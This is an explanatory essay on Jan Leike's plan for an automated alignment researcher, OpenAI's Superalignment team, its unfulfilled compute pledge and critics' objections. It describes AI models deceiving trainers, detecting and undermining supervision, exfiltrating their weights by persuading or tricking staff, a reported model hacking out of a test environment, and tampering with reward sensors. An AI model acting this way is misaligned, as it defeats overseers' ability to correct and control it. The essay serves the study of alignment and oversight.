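# Jan Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher and OpenAI's Superalignment team

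## The Superalignment team: its goals, its compute and its end

Superalignment was a research team at OpenAI that existed from July 2023 to May 2024. Its task was to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people before anyone built them. The founders gave themselves four years, and OpenAI pledged a large share of its computing power to the problem. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could do most alignment research about as well as human experts, and to have it do much of the remaining research.

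Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend, including when they cannot check its work directly. A superintelligence is an AI system much smarter than people across most tasks. None existed in 2023, so the team was preparing for a problem it could study only through weaker models.

The plan came largely from Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders. Leike first worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. He then spent four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and moved to OpenAI in early 2021, where he became head of alignment. In May 2024 he left for Anthropic, a rival company, where he now leads the Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

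In 2022, before the team existed, Leike set out his plan in his Substack newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He proposed an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), an AI system aligned just well enough to help align its successors. OpenAI published an alignment plan that year, which Leike co-wrote and then defended in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises that post as arguing that alignment is solvable despite serious technical difficulties. The team's announcement and a round of interviews came in the summer of 2023. Someone who had heard Leike interviewed wrote a forum post that year, *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*. Leike looked back on his 2022 optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026).

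### The announcement of July 2023

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, announced the team on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*. They wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade, and that it could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction. They focused on superintelligence rather than artificial general intelligence (roughly, a single system as smart as a person) because they did not know how fast the technology would advance and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

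They argued for a new team because the existing method was weak. OpenAI aligned ChatGPT largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The method depends on the raters' judgement. If a rater cannot see the bug in a long piece of code, the rater gives it a good mark and the model learns to produce more flawed code.

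That dependence is why Leike and Sutskever expected RLHF to fail for systems much smarter than the people supervising them. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike told Filan that RLHF assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing. Nobody, he said, could read and grade the output of the equivalent of millions of virtual researchers. A subtler problem is that people rank an answer higher when it sounds true to them, so the training rewards a model for telling them what they want to hear. The announcement's footnotes added two assumptions that might break down: that models carry their good behaviour over from training into use, and that they can't detect supervision during training and undermine it.

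Leike and Sutskever divided the work of aligning the automated researcher into training, validation and stress testing. For training, they wanted to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, and to understand how a model applies what it learns on supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. For validation, they planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. For stress testing, they planned to deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their methods detected the misalignment.

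The team worked only on the technical problem, which Leike described to Filan as aligning one AI system with one set of human values. He treated which values those should be, and how society should choose them, as a separate question that also needed an answer. Other groups at OpenAI continued to handle misuse, bias, economic disruption and the safety of current products.

OpenAI's alignment team had previously had two halves: "practical alignment", which worked on the company's most capable models, and "scalable alignment", which worked on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT's success, the practical work spread across other teams, and Leike estimated that it came to involve probably more than a hundred people. The scalable half became Superalignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported a post by Leike from the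 time saying that most of the old alignment team had joined. He had about 20 people when he spoke to Filan, expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year, and thought it unlikely that the team would pass a hundred within the four years. The growth was supposed to come from copies of the AI researcher. He and Sutskever wanted to hire machine learning experts, including those who had never worked on alignment, because they regarded superintelligence alignment as fundamentally a machine learning problem.

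### Four years, worked backwards

The team's stated goal was to solve the "core technical challenges" of superintelligence alignment in four years, which Leike took to mean by mid-2027. He told Filan he wanted a target that was ambitious but felt achievable, and soon enough that the results would still be useful if AI progressed very fast.

Leike worked backward from mid-2027. The automated researcher should be mostly done by mid-2026, three years in, leaving a year to use it on aligning superintelligence itself. By mid-2025, the team should already have a good idea of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and should have broken the problem down far enough that most of the remaining work was engineering. The team therefore had about two years to answer the open research questions.

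This schedule depended on how soon a model would be capable enough to serve as an automated researcher, which the team did not control. Leike said that his group had tried hard to get useful alignment research out of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but had found it not smart enough. If capabilities came late, the project would take longer, but the danger would also come later. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive in less than four years, the plan would have to change. If the models were good enough but the alignment techniques were not, Leike said, the team would have to tell the public it had missed its goal and then decide what to do next. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer".

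The founders said in a footnote to the announcement that the problem would count as solved only once the team had also persuaded other researchers in machine learning and AI safety, with evidence and argument, that the solution worked. Leike's fear behind this standard was a system that is probably fine but still worries a few experts, while every week of delay loses a great deal of money. He argued that a system everyone agrees is misaligned will not be released. Good measurements of alignment would help settle a dispute over the less certain case. He added that his own team should not act as auditor, because it was not independent of OpenAI and people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe.

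### The 20% pledge

OpenAI said that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, which in practice means access to large numbers of specialised chips. Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI had access to at that moment and everything it had ordered.

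The pledge was therefore a fifth of a fixed quantity, spread over four years, so its share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would have equalled a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. Filan asked whether the proportion would hold as new chips came in, and Leike did not promise that it would. He said the team might need much less than the pledged amount, or might need more and have to ask for it, and he was optimistic that the team would get more if it had a good use for it.

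Leike said the figure had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could keep the promise while still training state-of-the-art models. He believed it was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made, plausibly larger than all the others combined. The size also followed from his bet on turning compute into alignment, since more chips would mean more research once an automated researcher worked. A team of 20 people would hardly need a fifth of OpenAI's chips for small experiments, but it might need that many to run a vast number of automated researchers.

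The wording did not specify how the compute would be spread over the four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The wording was also a little vague about who would receive the compute. OpenAI had dedicated it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but it also expected many other teams to contribute. On a strict reading, some of the 20% could therefore have gone elsewhere in the company.

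### The end of the team

Within five months, Superalignment had in practice lost one of its two leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. By that account, he was already considering it when he and Leike launched the team. Some reports said Sutskever led Superalignment remotely after the vote, but Kahn's sources denied this. They said that he had no access to its work after November, and that without him nobody on the team had the standing inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its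 compute.

*Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported Sutskever's formal departure on 14 May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and explained why in a series of posts on X on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his main charge, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. A little over ten months into the team's four-year timeline, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned its members, then about 25 people, within the company.

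Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received the promised compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got only an ordinary allocation in OpenAI's quarterly compute budget, far below 20%. The team also asked for "flex" compute, extra chips that OpenAI researchers could request for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn's questions. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

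Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said access got worse after the fight over Altman in November. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would make the boardroom fight a poor explanation for the shortage. All of them spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or equity. Leike's public complaint supports their account of a shortage, though he gave no figure.

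In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. The blogger thezvi reproduced its main passages on Superalignment in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually had between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the pledged compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that creating the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

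The 20% pledge referred to compute OpenAI owned or had on order in July 2023, while the 1–2% is a share of the company's compute during the team's life, so the gap between them is not exactly tenfold or twentyfold. Growth in OpenAI's compute could explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the total had reached at least ten times the July 2023 amount within ten months. The figures fit a back-loaded pledge more easily, since OpenAI could have delivered 1% or 2% in the first year and most of the compute in the fourth. But OpenAI closed the team in the first year, and Murati reportedly said the commitment was unrealistic, not that the chips would come later. Accounts from ten people, some of whom may be the same people speaking to both publications, suggest that OpenAI broke its pledge, though the exact share is an insider estimate.

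Leike's plan depended on converting large amounts of compute into alignment research, but his team lacked both the compute and, by his own account of GPT-4, a model good enough to use it on. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, which is evidence about the company's priorities but very weak evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher can work.

OpenAI has answered only parts of this. It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but it disputed the researchers' belief, reported by Farrow and Marantz, that it was reserving better hardware for profit-making work. On the closure, OpenAI said that it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought this change might be sensible but granted that critics had good reason for doubt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's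 posts with thanks and said their approach involved a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a turn away from theoretical work on future models and towards testing the ones OpenAI was then developing. By 2026 Altman was telling The New Yorker, in remarks quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

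## Leike's case for building an automated alignment researcher first

In 2023, Leike told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence and that people alive today might be unable to find a way. His plan requires them to align only the automated researcher, rather than a superintelligence.

If people can work out how to align that system, he argued, then the system should be able to work out how to align the next one, since it is as capable as they are. Its owner can also run as many copies as the available chips allow, and each copy can work faster than a person. A human team can grow only by finding and training rare specialists, so he bet on turning compute into alignment research. The copies would first help to align their own successor, which would help to align the model after it, until some later system was capable enough to solve the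 full problem of aligning superintelligence. At every step, people would need enough confidence in the new model to rely on its research.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a Substack post from late 2023, Leike conceded that the automated researcher might fail too, because aligning superintelligence could be too difficult or even impossible. But a system that outperforms human researchers at the relevant tasks, and is much easier to copy, should do at least as well as they would. The plan can therefore be the best one available even if alignment turns out to be very hard, provided the system is that good and is trying to help.

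Speed was another reason. Leike told Filan that a fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve greatly from one week to the next, was reasonably likely. Human researchers could not keep up with that, but automated ones might do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Whatever his team did, he expected other people to build AI that could do machine learning research. He did not intend to make the models smarter himself, but he wanted to be ready to trust such AI with alignment when it arrived.

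### What automating 99.9% of the work would yield

Leike expected AI to take over one type of task after another, while people focused on the rest. He thought the industry would automate ordinary machine learning engineering anyway, such as writing experiments, running them and reading the results. His team would focus on tasks specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would most improve oversight or what to do after finishing a paper. He told Filan that to produce a lot of research, the system would have to do "99 or 99.9%" of the tasks, which would multiply output by 10, 100 or 1,000.

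Those multiples follow from simple arithmetic, though he did not derive them. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of human work and AI takes over a share f of it. People still spend 1,000 × (1 − f) hours on each project, so they can finish 1/(1 − f) projects in the time one used to take. At 90% automation they spend 100 hours per project and output rises 10-fold. At 99% they spend 10 hours and output rises 100-fold, and at 99.9% they spend one hour and output rises 1,000-fold. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies output by 10, as much as automating the first 90% does.

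The formula assumes that human time is the only limit, so there must be enough chips that nobody waits for the AI's share of the work, and experiments must not take months to run. The share f must be measured in hours rather than tasks, because the 1% of tasks left to people might be the slowest. The formula also assumes that the AI's work is as good as the human work it replaces and that checking it takes no time.

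### Why this system should be easier to align

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published in December 2022, Leike compared the automated researcher with a general-purpose AI agent that acts in the world like a chief executive. The automated researcher can be worse than people at most things. It needs to know little about biology or society, and developers could remove such knowledge as a precaution. It can work without an internet connection, deal with only a few people and keep no memory from one task to the next. It need not even be fully aligned, as long as it is useful and people throw away any result they cannot rigorously check.

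Leike also thought the automated researcher could work without long-run goals, which are a risk because an AI system that plans far ahead might plan against its owners. He proposed giving it small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment. Filan objected that choosing what to do next requires a view of the whole project, and that automating 99.9% of the research would include such choices. Leike answered that people could describe the broader aim in the prompt and rate each suggestion immediately, instead of waiting years to learn whether the project had succeeded. A program would then link the small tasks together. He accepted that a system trained on final results might be more capable.

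That lost ability is an alignment tax, meaning any extra cost or loss of ability accepted in return for a more aligned system. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike measured lost performance by the extra compute a model needs to make up for it. A company selling a chatbot might lose customers over a 10% tax, but an automated researcher has no customers, so he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. A hundredfold tax would cost about as much as developing the model. He warned that the tax could compound if each generation needed a higher one than the last, and that delay would still matter because alignment research has to keep pace with AI capabilities.

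Some of these advantages are hard to keep in a system that does alignment research. Leike wrote in 2022 that the system would not need to run arbitrary code, but the tasks he described to Filan the next year included running machine learning experiments. It is also hard to keep the system narrow. Leike acknowledged in the late 2023 post that developers could not really control a model's mix of skills, so a model that beat human alignment researchers at every relevant task would probably be far better than people at many other things.

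### What language models changed

Leike once thought of alignment as a search for a single, complete solution, but he dropped this view as language models improved. A few years earlier, agents that learned from scratch by playing games had seemed the most likely route to advanced AI. They would have been good at winning but known little about human values. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with detailed knowledge of what people care about.

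They also proved easy to adjust. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with RLHF on about 50,000 human comparisons. People preferred its answers to those of an untuned model more than 100 times its size. Leike told Wiblin that when he worked on the first RLHF experiments with deep learning, he thought the method would probably not work so well in the time available.

He took this as evidence that alignment was easier than he had feared, though he called it winning "on easy mode", since the models were not yet smarter than the people rating them. He also granted that a model can know exactly what people want and not care, like a very competent sociopath. He was less worried about models developing long-term goals, because the first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting the next piece of text. But he later noted in *Alignment is not solved* that reinforcement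 learning had become much more important, and that early models trained heavily with it had shown worrying behavior, including deception.

His other reasons were practical. He expected language models to keep getting smarter, and much alignment work consists of reading and writing text. He also thought researchers could make steady progress once they had a system that barely worked and a score that showed whether a change had improved it.

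### Evaluation is easier than generation

Leike argued that people could check the AI's research without redoing it, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. If they had to redo the research, the plan would save little time. A shopper can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one, and football fans can tell who is winning. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of mathematical problems has solutions that are hard to find but quick to check.

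For academic research, he pointed to an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, in four reviews of three hours each. The committees still agreed on 77% of decisions about whether to accept a paper.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the share that NeurIPS accepts, would agree 62.5% of the time. The reviews clearly carried some information, but two committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike claimed only that the principle held for the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

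The hours matter as well. Twelve hours is 1.2% of 1,000. If people check all of the AI's work at that rate, each project costs them 1 − f + 0.012f of its original hours, and the gain shrinks accordingly:

| Share of work automated | Output if checking is free | Output if checking takes 1.2% of the original time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10 times | 9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 46 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 77 times |

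Even if everything except checking were automated, output could increase only about 83-fold. A thousandfold increase would require people to check the work much faster than NeurIPS reviewers do, or check only a sample of it.

Leike listed exceptions to the principle. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers cannot test nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. The exceptions closest to AI research involve deliberate deception. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it. Reviewers also cannot safely run code that might contain an attack, and rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

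Leike also argued that research would depend on this principle even if humans did all of it. If recognising a good solution were no easier than inventing one, whoever found it could not convince anyone else to use it. The argument is good when the researchers are honest, but weaker for a dishonest AI researcher, because Leike's own examples suggest that deliberately hidden flaws are much harder to find than ordinary mistakes.

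### Training the researcher and checking the result

Leike's answer to the checking problem was scalable oversight, the general name for using AI to help people judge AI work. He was especially interested in recursive reward modeling, in which each trained assistant helps people evaluate, and so train, the next system on harder tasks. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) described it as a series of levels. At level one, people can judge the work unaided, so ordinary RLHF is enough. At level two, they need an assistant trained on level-one tasks. For example, a programmer might not find the bugs in a large body of code but can confirm a bug that an assistant points out. At level three, people need an assistant trained on level-two tasks, perhaps because proving that the bug exists takes a test so complicated that it needs checking too.

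In the same talk he said that level two might achieve a lot, because it would give people all the alignment research whose flaws they could recognise once someone pointed them out. But it is hard to know which level a task belongs to. A model might understand this better than its supervisors, recognise a task that they cannot yet judge, and exploit their inability to do so. Leike said he did not know how to solve this.

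The other half of the training plan was generalization from tasks that people can judge to tasks that they cannot. A model trained to avoid bugs might learn to avoid all bugs or only the bugs that people notice, and the training data would look the same in either case. The team tested a version of this, called weak-to-strong generalization, by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one and measuring how far the stronger model exceeded its supervisor. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reported promising first results with a small model supervising GPT-4.

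Leike explained why he wanted both methods in a post on combining them. People could use AI assistance to produce better labels, then train a strong model to generalize from them. They could also train one model with each method and have the two check each other's answers. He disliked relying on generalization alone for work nobody could check, which he called a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably know when its supervisors were taking that leap, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them.

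Leike's rough guess was that these methods had to work on models with up to about 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level model. He put superintelligence at more than 10 billion times, and left the rest of that distance to the automated researcher. Within the factor of 10,000, simple weak-to-strong generalization might cover a factor of 10, and the advantage of evaluation over generation another 10 to 100. Scalable oversight or other methods would have to cover the remaining 10 to 100.

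Training alone could not show whether the resulting model was trustworthy, because an aligned model and a deceptive one will behave the same way while people are watching. Leike therefore wanted to keep some tests out of training. One was interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which might reveal signs of deception. He told Wiblin that training a model to pass an interpretability test would probably just make the test useless.

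The researchers would have to automate the work to search a whole model in detail. OpenAI had already made a first attempt by asking GPT-4 to explain each of roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Most of the explanations were poor, but a program could score them, which gave the researchers scores to improve. Leike thought interpretability would help, but he did not think it was strictly necessary and had no good account of how it could solve alignment by itself.

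The deliberately misaligned model in the final stress test might have a secret but harmless aim, such as running code that does nothing. Leike hoped that many different checks together would make it too hard for any existing model to lie consistently.

### A worked example: the discriminator-critique gap

The discriminator-critique gap, one of Leike's measurements, compares how often a model can detect flaws with how often its critiques mention them. Researchers start with a piece of work, such as a computer program, and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train one copy of a model, the "discriminator", to tell sound versions from flawed ones. They ask another copy to write a critique of the flawed version and check whether the critique mentions the flaw. The gap is the difference between the two success rates.

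Suppose the discriminator identifies 90 of 100 flawed programs, but the critiques mention the flaw in only 60. This gap of 30 percentage points suggests that the model has information about many flaws that it does not report. A small gap is more reassuring because, if a copy of the same model had hidden an attack in the code, the critic would probably recognise and mention it.

The method's main advantage is that researchers don't need a complete list of the flaws in a difficult piece of work. They know which version is worse because they made it worse. But they have to assume that training the discriminator brings out any relevant information the model contains. Leike thought this reasonable because the training can draw on every part of the network. In his simplified illustration, if a single neuron held the answer, the number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm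 of the number of neurons, so a billion neurons would require about 30 examples.

The gap cannot reveal a flaw that the model does not detect. A listener at Leike's talk raised another problem, that a discriminator might learn to recognise traces of tampering instead of the flaw itself. Leike agreed that avoiding this could be quite difficult. Filan worried that people might reward critiques that merely sounded convincing. Leike called this one of the key things to find out, and proposed testing it with a deliberately deceptive model.

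Leike and his colleagues had tried the method in 2022 on text summaries. In a randomised trial, people who saw critiques written by a model of the GPT-3.5 generation found 50% more flaws than people who did not. The discriminator-critique gap was surprisingly small, which encouraged Leike, but it did not shrink as the models grew, which worried him. He also acknowledged that careless human raters might partly explain the result. The study showed that a fairly weak model could help people with a fairly easy task, one much easier than checking alignment research.

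### Self-exfiltration

An automated researcher has to be capable enough to help but not so capable that using it is reckless. In his 2023 Substack post *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, Leike proposed a specific ability to watch for. Self-exfiltration means a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a server its owner does not control. A company can shut down or delete a harmful model on its own servers, but not one that has copied itself elsewhere, and it could probably never track down every copy.

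A model could escape by persuading an employee to help, tricking one, or exploiting a weakness in the company's security. Leike wanted companies to test their models against their own engineers and systems. Once a model could escape, the company would have to show that the model was aligned well enough not to seriously try.

The plan would therefore be safest if models became useful for alignment research before they became able to escape. Leike suggested measuring both abilities and comparing them. When Wiblin asked whether the ability to escape might come first, Leike said the order was uncertain but he was fairly optimistic. Three years later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way out of a test environment. Doing so takes some of the same skills as escaping, even if the model does not copy its weights.

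### Leike's odds

In the summer of 2023, Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the team a 15% chance of success. Leike replied that the market was about success within four years, which could be much harder than succeeding eventually. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% in 2022. His reasons were essentially the five he had published in December 2022, so he seems to have become more confident in the same argument.

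## The skeptics' objections and Leike's replies

Many people who worked on alignment thought Leike's plan was much less likely to succeed than he did. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), one of the most detailed critiques, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the team and its compute but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. Leike replied in a comment under the post. He had already answered earlier critics in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Filan raised further doubts in an interview with Leike.

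### Whether a useful system is already a dangerous one

In the 2022 post, Leike discussed an objection he associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about alignment. On this view, good alignment research requires planning, which means modelling the world and finding inventive ways to reach a goal. A smart AI will plan, and a researcher who cannot do the same will not foresee how it might seek power. But an AI that can plan can also use that skill to seek power itself, so any AI good enough to do the research is too dangerous to run.

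Leike replied that a much weaker system could clearly help, and that his team would be able to demonstrate this with fairly ordinary models. His example was a theorem prover, a program that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. A separate program can check every proof mechanically, so nobody has to trust the prover. Mowshowitz agreed that such a tool would be useful and could be safe, but he asked why OpenAI was then describing its goal as a human-level researcher. If the tool does not plan, either a person has to, and remains the bottleneck, or another AI does. The theorem prover is a reply to the claim that every useful system is dangerous, but not to the claim that a system able to do 99% of the research is dangerous. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem describes what people mean by a safe system.

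Filan asked whether any problems would be left for such a capable system to solve once people had aligned it. It would have to be creative, able to plan and very good at thinking about misalignment, so aligning it might require the solution it was supposed to find. Leike said this was ultimately an empirical question, because it is hard to predict the order in which larger models gain different skills. When Filan pressed him on what would be left, he said a superintelligence posed a different problem, since it would work in every domain and people would need more confidence in it than a set of experiments could give. He hoped for formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, though he didn't think anyone knew what that would look like.

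That reply shows that the automated researcher would have plenty to do, but it doesn't show that people can align the researcher without solving much of the same problem. If a human-level system can deceive its trainers, the trainers need a reliable way to detect deception before they can use its research.

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, argued that people have to solve alignment before they build human-level AI, or they will not control it. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, Leike replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a roughly human-level system would be much easier to align well enough. Leahy called this a sensible point but asked how OpenAI would keep the system at human level. Mowshowitz had the same worry. Leike told him that language models were moving through the human range fairly slowly, and put GPT-4 at about the level of a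 well-read college undergraduate. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research if they were sufficiently aligned. The length of that period, and whether it would come before models were dangerous, depended on models that did not exist yet.

Leike proposed combining small tasks so that the system would not need long-term goals. Filan suspected that a language model might acquire such goals anyway. People who write research papers have projects and careers to advance, and a model that learns to predict their writing might learn their goals too. Leike agreed that this could happen but expected it to happen late, because training finds simple patterns first, and simulating someone who pursues a long-term goal, along with the world's response, is a very complicated way to predict the next word. He added that researchers should test for it, and his argument gives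 a reason to expect some warning only if they do.

### Errors that pass from one generation to the next

Mowshowitz compared the plan to a game of telephone. He argued that at every step a less capable system has to align a more capable one, and that alignment is so imprecise and hard to measure that it gets worse by default. The plan would work only if some later system could recover the alignment that earlier ones had lost. For example, if each step had a 95% chance of preserving people's intentions, ten steps in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time.

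Leike denied that alignment has to be passed from one model to the next. Suppose developers train a model with RLHF, and the model suggests a change to RLHF that would make it invent fewer facts. The developers can then retrain the same model with the improved method. The retrained model is more aligned than the one that suggested the change, and people did the aligning both times. Leike also compared the plan to building the first compiler, a program that translates programming languages into machine code. Nobody would write a modern compiler entirely in machine code, but programmers can write a minimal one that way and use it to compile a better version written mostly in the new language.

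This is a good answer to the claim that errors must accumulate, because a method can be better than the system that proposed it. But people have to be able to judge the method. Leike told Wiblin that an AI doing alignment research would have a big opportunity to nudge people towards bad techniques that gave it or future systems power over them. He noted that fake research by human scientists has sometimes survived for decades. Compilers have a similar weakness. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can insert a flaw into every later compiler it builds, even when the code people read is clean.

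### Checking may fail where it matters most

Leike argued in part that NeurIPS papers take far longer to write than to review. Mowshowitz thought this comparison was misleading because scientists spend most of their time on operations, paperwork and writing up results. Similarly, painting a house might take 20 hours and judging the colour 20 seconds, but almost none of the 20 hours went into choosing the colour. The comparison therefore doesn't show that judging an idea is easier than having it. People would still save a lot of time if AI did the routine work.

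Mowshowitz also thought that the NeurIPS committees' 77% agreement was poor. When two committees disagree about a paper, at least one of them is wrong. In 100 papers they would disagree on 23, which means at least 23 wrong decisions out of 200, or about one in nine. (He put it at one in eight.)

His more important point was that a high average success rate offers little protection against deception. If checking is easy for 99% of tasks and hard for 1%, the trouble will come in the 1%, because that is where an AI can get away with deceiving people. In his reply, Leike accepted that it can be very hard to tell who is ahead in a game of chess, and that anyone who could do it reliably would also play well. But he said it is very easy to tell who has won. Alignment research rarely has such a clear ending. The decisive result would be how a superintelligence behaves when nobody can stop it, and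 that would come too late.

Mowshowitz also expected that developers who remove every fault an automated test detects may end up with a model whose faults the test cannot detect. Leike replied that this depends on how heavily they rely on the test. Researchers have chosen image-recognition models by their scores on the same ImageNet test for years, which has distorted the scores somewhat without making the test useless. If developers submit one model a week to the interpretability team, they learn at most one bit a week, the answer to a yes-or-no question. This limit is sensible, but a company in a hurry would have a reason to submit models more often.

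In an online discussion of the team's announcement, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, asked Leike about a more technical difficulty, the "obfuscated arguments" problem. Some forms of scalable oversight have two AI systems debate a question before a human judge, in the hope that an honest system can expose a dishonest one. But the dishonest system can sometimes make a false claim that the honest one cannot refute, even if it knows the claim is false.

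Prime numbers provide an example. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run such a test quickly even on a number hundreds of digits long, but finding a divisor may be practically impossible. If a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, an honest debater who has to name a divisor to win will lose.

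Leike had answered this example in the 2022 post by arguing that people can learn how the tests work and accept the result as evidence, without needing a divisor. He found it harder to deal with a model that has a reliable intuition it cannot explain. Such a model might design a drug by predicting the body's response in detail. People could not tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, which could miss slow side effects. If a model wrote research code based on an unexplained intuition, an AI assistant could point out the missing evidence, and people would have to throw the code away whether the intuition was correct or the model was trying to sneak in a bug. This makes the research safer but imposes an alignment tax, which Leike conceded could be substantial.

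Leike told Wei Dai that there had never been good reason to expect debate or recursive reward modeling to scale indefinitely. He said the methods only had to scale far enough to supervise alignment research, and he did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle to that for a while.

Lowering the target in this way helps only if alignment research is relatively easy to check, and Leike himself gave a reason to doubt that it is. When Filan suggested using experts to test whether an AI had misled non-experts, Leike objected that alignment researchers disagree about so many things that their own judgements might be wrong. In that case, even an AI that was not trying to deceive anyone could mislead the researchers, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues later argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

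### Judging proposals or judging results

Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF with Leike, took a position between Leike and his critics. In a discussion with Wei Dai, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Christiano agreed with Leike's high-level points but thought that Leike counted expected successes as good news and left out comparable disappointments. He and Leike may also have differed on whether people should judge an AI's proposed actions before it carries them out, which Christiano called process-based supervision, or let it act and judge the outcome.

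Suppose an AI proposes a new way to train honest models. Under process-based supervision, people approve the method only if they can see why it should work. The AI may know of a better method that they cannot understand, but they will reject it and lose performance. If they judge outcomes instead, they run the method and reward the AI for a high honesty score. They can then benefit from methods they do not understand, but the AI might get the highest score by seizing control of the sensors, the reward signal or the computers that produce the score. Christiano feared that this could lead to an abrupt takeover. Process-based supervision still carries some danger, because a large loss of performance would suggest that the AI understands things its supervisors do not, which could help it deceive them.

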